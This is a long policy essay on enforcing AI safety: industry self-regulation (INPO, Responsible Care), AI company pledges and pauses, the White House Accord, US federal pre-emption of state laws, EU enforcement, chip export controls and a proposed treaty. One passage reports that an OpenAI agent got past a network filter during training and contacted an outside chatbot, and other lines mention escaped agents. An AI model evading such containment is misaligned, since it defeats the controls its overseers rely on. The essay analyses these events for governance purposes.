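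A stricter legal limit may have little effect without much enforcement. In December 2014, Scotland cut its drink-drive limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, with plenty of publicity. Houra Haghpanahan and colleagues (2019) found no fall in road accidents compared with England and Wales, and suspected that weak enforcement was the reason.

Enforcement therefore explains the sudden falls. The change in attitudes probably stopped drink-driving from returning each time the police relaxed enforcement, as it had after 1967, but no study has isolated that effect.

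### The gene-edited babies

Scientists set the norm for heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA that a child will pass on, before most governments had considered penalties. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. China's academy of sciences co-hosted the summit. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited the practice but set no criminal penalty.

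In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him within days. But several had known about his plans, and the norm against such experiments, though it made them uneasy, was too weak to make them report him. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement and objected in a private email.

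In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). It had to convict him of practising medicine illegally, because no law dealt specifically with edited embryos. China created a specific offence for them in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable genome editing and none expressly allowed it.

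This looks like a success for a norm that later became law, and as far as anyone knows, few people have followed He's example. But there was little money in heritable editing, and the norm has not yet been tested against a profitable product that parents want to buy. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study the technique, with Sam Altman of OpenAI among its backers. The company says it will not go ahead unless the technique proves safe.

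### What the public wants from AI law

Most Americans say they want AI regulated. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In another 2025 poll, of 2,000 adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, commissioned that poll. People can easily agree that something should be safe first, and neither survey asked them to give up a product they use.

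In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other reports of the same poll say the question covered AI as well as data centres, which makes the answers harder to interpret. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, but that data centres were not the most important issue.

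Voters also decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, more than half of them in Ohio, and sided against the industry in all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other trackers give different totals. Some measures were bans, and others only advised officials.

These votes are weak evidence about AI safety. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. The researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that when people explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Landes likewise describes the ballot measures as decisions about permits and costs.

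Politicians have responded first to what voters complained about. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits and electricity prices, but it has not yet passed the bill. Bills on the safety of frontier models are further behind, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) shows. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Democrats will control Congress and President Trump can veto what they pass.

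Public pressure can also lead politicians to make promises they don't keep. Before the election, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. The state shut down its automatic permit system only after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Abbott lost to an opponent who had called his halt a pause "in name only".

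### Shame and the AI industry

Some critics of AI try to make people ashamed of using it. The writer and technologist Anil Dash, himself a critic, argues in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI* (2026) that this mostly makes users quieter about using it. Companies earn just as much from customers who are embarrassed. Many people are embarrassed to be on Facebook but still use it, and Uber outlasted a campaign urging people to delete its app.

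There is some evidence that people hide their use of AI at work. In four experiments with more than 4,400 people, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2025) found that people judge colleagues who use AI to be lazier and less competent. People who used AI expected to be judged this way and were less willing to tell their managers. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI at work. Hidden use can be less safe. For example, a lawyer who conceals that a chatbot wrote his brief can't ask a colleague to check it for invented cases.

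Stigma against dangerous AI development would target the people who build and fund the most capable systems. Its supporters say it could deprive the industry of money and talent, because investors avoid companies that face scandal and tighter regulation, and talented graduates don't want jobs their families disapprove of.

Sceptics reply that pornography and gambling have thrived for decades despite mild disapproval because they make money. They argue that only a taboo as strong as the one against incest would work, and that a product hundreds of millions of people enjoy will never attract one. But pornography is an imperfect comparison. A small crew can make a film for a few thousand dollars, while a frontier model takes billions of dollars and many scarce specialists, so the AI industry has more to lose if even a minority of investors and researchers leave.

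Norms can also change faster than polls suggest. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a face in a photograph, then added people who insisted on another name. When they made up about a quarter of the group, the rest usually switched. But the participants' livelihoods didn't depend on the old name, so the result may not hold where people earn a living from the existing norm.

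A more troubling objection is that stigma may first drive away the researchers who worry most about safety, leaving behind those who care less about it.

The campaign against drink-driving suggests a narrower aim for AI. It made combining alcohol and driving shameful without asking anyone to give up either, and both alcohol and cars are still popular and profitable. The equivalent for AI might be turning off the safeguards on a model that can hack, then testing it with a route to the internet open. People could condemn that and still use ChatGPT. But friends can see a driver drinking before he picks up his keys, while outsiders can't see how Northlight runs its tests, so only its own staff could object in time.

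## Self-policing within the AI industry

Engineers from a rival developer could judge Northlight's tests in an afternoon if Northlight let them in. The rival also has a reason to care, because a disaster at one developer could bring stricter laws and angry customers to all of them. For this reason, companies in several dangerous industries have set rules for one another, with very different results.

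### What private pressure needs

An industry usually starts policing itself when its companies share a bad reputation. Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or think unsafe.

But a shared reputation also tempts each company to leave the prevention of scandals to the others. Suppose a scandal over an escaped agent at any of five developers would cost each of them $1 billion. Better isolation would cost Northlight $150 million a year and cut its yearly chance of causing a scandal by ten percentage points. That would save the five companies $500 million a year on average, but Northlight's share would be only $100 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The other four could threaten it with a sanction. If they would notice the poor isolation half the time, the sanction would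 have to exceed $100 million to make up the $50 million difference. Northlight could escape the sanction by leaving the group, so leaving would also have to cost it more than $100 million.

Customers can apply pressure through contracts. A hospital could refuse to buy a model that no outside laboratory has tested, and could sue if the developer lied about the test. This works only if the hospital can buy from another supplier. Insurers can set similar conditions for clients who need their cover.

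Staff can also use their bargaining power to win commitments from their employer, though they may have to keep defending them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and, within a few months of the protest, promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

### The nuclear operators' inspectors

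After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission said the nuclear industry should police its own standards as well as obey the regulator's. That December, the companies that ran American plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which takes its title from this fear, describes their self-regulation as a surprising success.

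The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later considered a similar body for oil companies. It described how INPO inspected a plant around 2010:

1. INPO assembled about 20 people. A third were its own inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection.
2. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where it watched how staff worked and how they handled a simulated emergency.
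3. It took another week or two to write its report and go through it with INPO's president.
4. The plant received a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and had to document how it would fix any problems.
5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

INPO inspected each of the 66 sites every two years. About 40% got the top grade, which one former executive compared to an Academy Award. A grade of 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

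Besides embarrassment, operators of plants with poor grades faced higher premiums from the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves. The insurer also required operators to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) or prove they had equivalent oversight, and no operator had ever left INPO. Federal rules require a plant to carry property insurance, so an operator that lost its cover could have put its licence at risk.

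GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 review by Congress's auditors, noted that INPO had no legal authority over its members. But INPO did report serious problems at particular plants to the NRC, the federal regulator. INPO inspectors began complaining about Peach Bottom, the plant with the sleeping operators, in December 1984. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, and the problems continued until the NRC closed the plant in March 1987. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. Trout says that INPO engineered the dismissals by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Peer pressure had achieved little in more than two years, but it became very effective once the NRC had closed the plant.

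The oil spill commission credited INPO with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and radiation accidents. INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine because federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. INPO also missed the acid damage at Davis-Besse, where the reactor lid corroded for years while the plant's owner was a member. Because INPO keeps its grades from the public, residents near a badly run plant can't add their own pressure.

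A good private inspector can also give the government an excuse to do less. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Congressional auditors disagreed, finding that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's reports in place of its own inspections. Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) reports that the NRC now plans fewer inspections, and that its chairman has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. By April, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many of the newcomers are start-ups that have never run a plant.

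### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had more than 100 recommended practices, but companies set their own targets and could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but it expelled nobody for that reason throughout the 1990s.

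King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. American plants above a certain size have to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners belong to the association, so members and non-members could be measured the same way. King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They scored each company by how far its plants were above or below that figure.

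The programme's members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with and improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The reductions sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme.

This is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which relies on companies that joined or left during the study, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look worse.

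In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of the programme. One found that membership increased a plant's pollution by about 16%, and the other found that it cut accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours, so members had more reason to take the advice on accidents. Most of the harm from an escaped AI agent would likewise fall on people outside the company.

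By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security rules that outsiders verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Why one worked better

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to spot a violation and don't profit from ignoring it. The nuclear industry had such outsiders, unlike the chemical industry. King repeats the point in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which finds that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check on members.

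Two industries can't prove a general rule, and these two also differed in other ways. There were only 26 nuclear operators in 2010, and for most of INPO's early history they were local monopolies, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a competitor. There are even fewer AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

### What AI developers have promised

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is, and the penalty for weakening the pledge was some bad press.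 The new version relies more on published reports about risk, which at least give outsiders something to criticise. Anthropic kept the original promise until it decided that doing so alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. The model of a race predicts this when a safe developer expects to lose everything to an unsafe one.

Employees of AI companies tried to apply pressure in July with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter does not bind their employers, so it creates no obligations that could be inspected or breached. Its influence depends on what the signatories would do if their managers ignored it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and he returned within days. A similar threat over safety would be hard to resist, but employees at several companies would have to make it at once,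 or the work would move to a rival.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used almost the same phrase on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators who work inside each developer, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could resemble INPO's visiting inspectors and see far more than an annual auditor. But the developer can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes awkward, and evaluators who may report only to the company have no regulator to turn to. Anthropic's draft bill would partly fix this by requiring evaluators to report imminent risks to the government.

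American antitrust law could block the coordination Amodei proposed. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown might count as such an agreement. Congress could grant an exemption, but it would also have to stop the companies from using their meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

Both developers have also paused work voluntarily. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI said that on 20 September one of its agents got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then announced a much broader pause for its most capable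 models and shelved a release planned for October.

These pauses probably cost a lot of money, so they are better evidence of good faith than a pledge. But only the company knows whether its computers are really idle. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, but it sets that standard and judges whether it has met it. Its August pause ended less than four weeks before the next escape, so it may have become confident too soon that time.

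### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking, to assign an internal team to check those controls, to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and to set up an independent board committee to oversee all of this work.

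Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to work out standards at regular meetings.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | The company itself | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator |
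| **Who hears of a bad result** | Rival chief executives, the insurer and, if it is serious, the NRC | The trade association | The company's board committee |
| **What can follow** | Embarrassment, higher premiums or a shutdown | Expulsion, which nobody suffered | Whatever the board decides |
| **Cost of leaving** | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of membership | Bad publicity |

The accord improves on early Responsible Care because it includes an outside check. But a bad result goes to the company's own board, and the accord does not require anyone to tell a regulator.

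Voluntary rules can still prepare the way for law. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi distinguishes soft law that develops into binding rules from soft law that replaces them, and warns that the second kind gives people a false sense of protection. To tell them apart, he looks for a built-in review, a timetable for binding rules, specific duties for named parties and some monitoring. He was writing about international declarations, but the same signs are useful here. The accord gives the companies specific duties and an auditor. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, it also mentions that its measures could become law, but this falls short of a timetable.

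Trump followed the accord on 4 October by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. In early December the accord was still voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on what a binding law should contain.

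### For and against leaving it to the companies

Companies can act faster than any government. OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, while California took four months to file a lawsuit that may last for years. They also have the experts. INPO could attract good inspectors because it matched industry salaries, which a public agency usually can't do, and the pay gap is probably wider in AI. Companies have the information too, and a developer might tell a group of peers it trusts about a near miss that it would hide from a prosecutor.

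Some safeguards depend on developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers four kinds of regulation and rates 20 methods of governing running AI models under each. Self-regulation without an outside certifier ranks last overall, and only it makes some of the methods impossible, because no trusted party can vouch for the results. However, it ranks first for keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Developers are well placed to protect this readability because they decide how to train their models.

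The case against self-policing rests mainly on competition. If Northlight pauses, its customers can switch to a rival the same day, and any company that refuses to join a pact gains from the others' restraint. Banking has already tried a scheme that members could leave. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

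An industry body may also weaken the standards it writes. The American Petroleum Institute (API) sets safety standards for oil drilling and lobbies for oil companies. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", and federal regulators had copied many of them into law. The commission wanted a safety institute separate from the lobbyists, but in 2011 the industry set one up inside the API. AI developers could avoid this mistake by keeping the body that inspects them separate from the one that lobbies for them.

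Companies' speed and expertise are good reasons to let them do much of the inspecting, but not to let them decide what happens after a bad inspection. The nuclear industry did best when it left last-resort enforcement to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

A legislature can turn a company's promises into legal duties without writing the technical rules itself. California's SB 53 does this by penalising large frontier developers that break their own published safety frameworks. If such a developer promises three months of testing in its framework but stops after one, the Attorney General can sue.

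Northlight can still weaken its commitment. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Northlight could therefore cut the three months to one, give a reason and comply with the law. It could also leave its boldest promises out of the framework. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so SB 53 probably doesn't cover a pledge that appears only in the policy. Lawmakers could partly address this by requiring notice before a weaker framework takes effect, which would give customers, staff and regulators time to object.

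Laws against deception apply to companies' promises even when no AI statute mentions them, and California's suit against OpenAI relies on such a law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the same approach to online privacy when few American laws governed how websites handled people's data. Companies published privacy policies voluntarily, and the FTC took action against those that broke them. Facebook settled such a case in 2011, accepting an order about its future conduct but paying no fine. The FTC later accused it of breaking the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year.

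A developer that announced an outside auditor and never hired one could face a similar case. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That is easier to show for "an independent laboratory tested this model" than for "we take safety seriously". Anthropic probably faces little risk from such a case over its pledge to pause, because it dropped the pledge openly.

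## Enforcement across states and national borders

The FTC could penalise Facebook because Facebook is an American company with American assets. A developer that dislikes its regulator can sometimes move away, sell from abroad or ask a friendlier government for help.

Suppose a state's testing rules cost Northlight, a hypothetical developer, $150 million a year, and moving its laboratory to a neighbouring state would cost the equivalent of $50 million a year. If the first state enforces alone, Northlight leaves with its jobs and taxes, and nobody is safer. If the neighbour has the same rules, Northlight gains nothing by moving. Both states might prefer that outcome, but each has a reason to wait for the other to act first.

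A large market can avoid this problem by basing its rules on where a model is sold instead of where it is developed. If Northlight earns a profit of $1 billion a year in the EU, it will spend $150 million to stay there, wherever its staff are based. It may then run the same tests everywhere, because training a separate model for Europe would cost more than it saved. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It depends on the company being unable to cheaply offer different versions of its product in different markets, and a developer can make some changes very cheaply, for example by switching off a feature for European users.

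A company can ignore a foreign regulator's fines if it doesn't need that regulator's market. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million. The privacy group noyb complained in 2025 that Clearview had ignored the fines. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another government's penalties. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission a local contact, but that representative may not be able to pay a fine.

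### Pre-emption in the United States

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that conflict with it. Congress can set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones, or it can bar states from going beyond the federal standard.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would, for three years, override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI and apply their general laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so it would probably survive. But OpenAI could argue that a court order about how it tests models would, in effect, regulate development.

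In exchange, large developers would have national duties much like those in the state laws. Fines could reach $1 million a day, compared with California's $1 million per violation. But developers would have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the bipartisan AI draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but pre-empt a California law on training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between laws it would federalize and laws it would pre-empt.

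Later versions have given the states more room:

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a 2025 budget bill | Would have stopped states enforcing AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | A three-year ceiling on laws about AI development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Introduced, not enacted |
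| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | A floor, so more protective state laws survive | Outline only, without full text |

The dates and terms of the last two come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the revision by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

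### What the White House can do alone

President Trump wants a national AI standard that places few burdens on companies. His December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

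An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has made that argument against each of the administration's moves. But federal pressure has still worked. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law required unconstitutional discrimination, and xAI also claimed that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had decided either point.

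In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration therefore did not have to challenge it in court.

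The November elections left these executive powers in place, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out, but they changed Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count, enough to block a ceiling on state law. They will still be four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster, and 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a veto if every member votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore considers pre-emption much less likely and gridlock a real possibility. Congress could also refuse to fund Justice Department lawsuits against states, although Trump would have to sign that budget.

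### One national rule or many enforcers

The case for a single federal rule usually starts with cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that some state laws require age checks while others restrict the personal data needed to make them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow.

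The cost argument is fairly weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws are similar and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Expertise is a better reason for a national rule. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the federal AI standards centre, which had $15 million, and few states could match that. A national rule is also easier to justify democratically, since a developer that trains one model for the whole country may in effect apply California's rules to people who can't vote there.

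States have acted while Congress has not. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A freeze could block laws like New York's RAISE Act 2.0.

Having several enforcers also makes a penalty more likely. If federal and state authorities each had an independent 10% chance of penalising Northlight, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19%. The June draft would keep this benefit by letting state attorneys general enforce the national rules, but states would lose the power to add a duty when the national one proves inadequate.

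Experience with mortgage lending suggests that overriding state laws can lead companies to take more risks. In 2004 a federal banking regulator exempted national banks from many state laws against predatory loans. Lei Ding and colleagues (2012) linked the exemption to riskier lending by those banks in states that had strong laws, in the years before the financial crisis.

A floor with federal and state enforcement seems the best of these options for frontier safety, but it leaves room for dispute about what counts as "more protective". A state law with faster reporting but smaller fines could be considered more or less protective. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association proposed a different division in November, in which the federal government would oversee national and international risks and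 states would govern uses of AI in areas they already supervise.

### Trade threats against European enforcement

American developers want access to the European market, but Europe also sells a great deal to America. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened tariffs in response. In December, after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's technology laws, from entering the United States.

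The side threatening tariffs has the financial advantage. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each additional percentage point of tariff would come to roughly €5 billion a year, while the maximum AI Act fine on Northlight would be $300 million.

The Commission issued both fines anyway, though the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up Google's for several days. There would be no public record of cases that officials never opened or fines they quietly reduced. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic will be a harder test, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could worsen relations with Washington.

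Some Europeans want the Commission to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that asks EU leaders to be ready to use every available power, including removal from the market. It also asks the EU to independently check developers' claims about their computing power and test results. Uuk reports that Brussels hopes a politically weakened Trump will be more open to a global agreement on AI, but he still controls much of American trade policy.

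### Export controls on chips

The United States already enforces one AI rule outside its borders. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them.

A civil penalty can be up to twice the value of the illegal sale. If a seller makes a profit of 30% on each sale, that maximum deters it once the chance of a penalty reaches 15%. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Recent cases show that the government does use these powers:

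- In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.
- In December 2025 prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.
- In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment that reached China's largest chipmaker through South Korea. That was twice the value of the shipments.
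- In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China. They allege that the group set up thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors.

Smuggling has continued on a large scale. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling. At the time, the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a major smuggling route.

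The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and large Nvidia customer, shows how slowly enforcement can move. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Lau and colleagues. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology.

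US export policy may affect China's supply of AI chips more than smuggling does. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, about six times the median estimate of a year's smuggling. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

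Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad without importing them, a loophole the Commerce Department addressed in November. Congress may add further limits to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. This verification would also help with enforcing a treaty, which is a more ambitious task.

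### What a treaty would have to do

Export controls target developers in other countries, whereas a treaty would have to bind the countries that sign it. Those countries would need to agree on what inspectors look for, who decides whether a country has broken the rules, and what happens if it has.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published one of the most detailed drafts in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it. Its enforcement would work roughly like this:

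1. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
2. Owners of more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep it in registered facilities, where inspectors could check its use.
3. An international body, supervised by a council of member states, would track chips from the factory onwards. It would collect tips from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and could inspect suspected secret sites.
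4. Countries that broke the rules would face trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, members could use sabotage or military force to stop a dangerous project, even in a country that had never joined.

The limit is 16 chips because a cluster that small computes too slowly to need inspection. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

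As with the computing limits in RAISE Act 2.0, though, better training methods would gradually make these thresholds too high. MIRI therefore proposes banning research that makes training more efficient in dangerous ways, as well as limiting chips. Checking what scientists are thinking about is much harder than counting hardware, and would require a government to monitor them closely. The draft also concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

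### The nuclear precedent

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A government declares its material, and inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, goes missing. If a country can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's 35-member board can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either measure.

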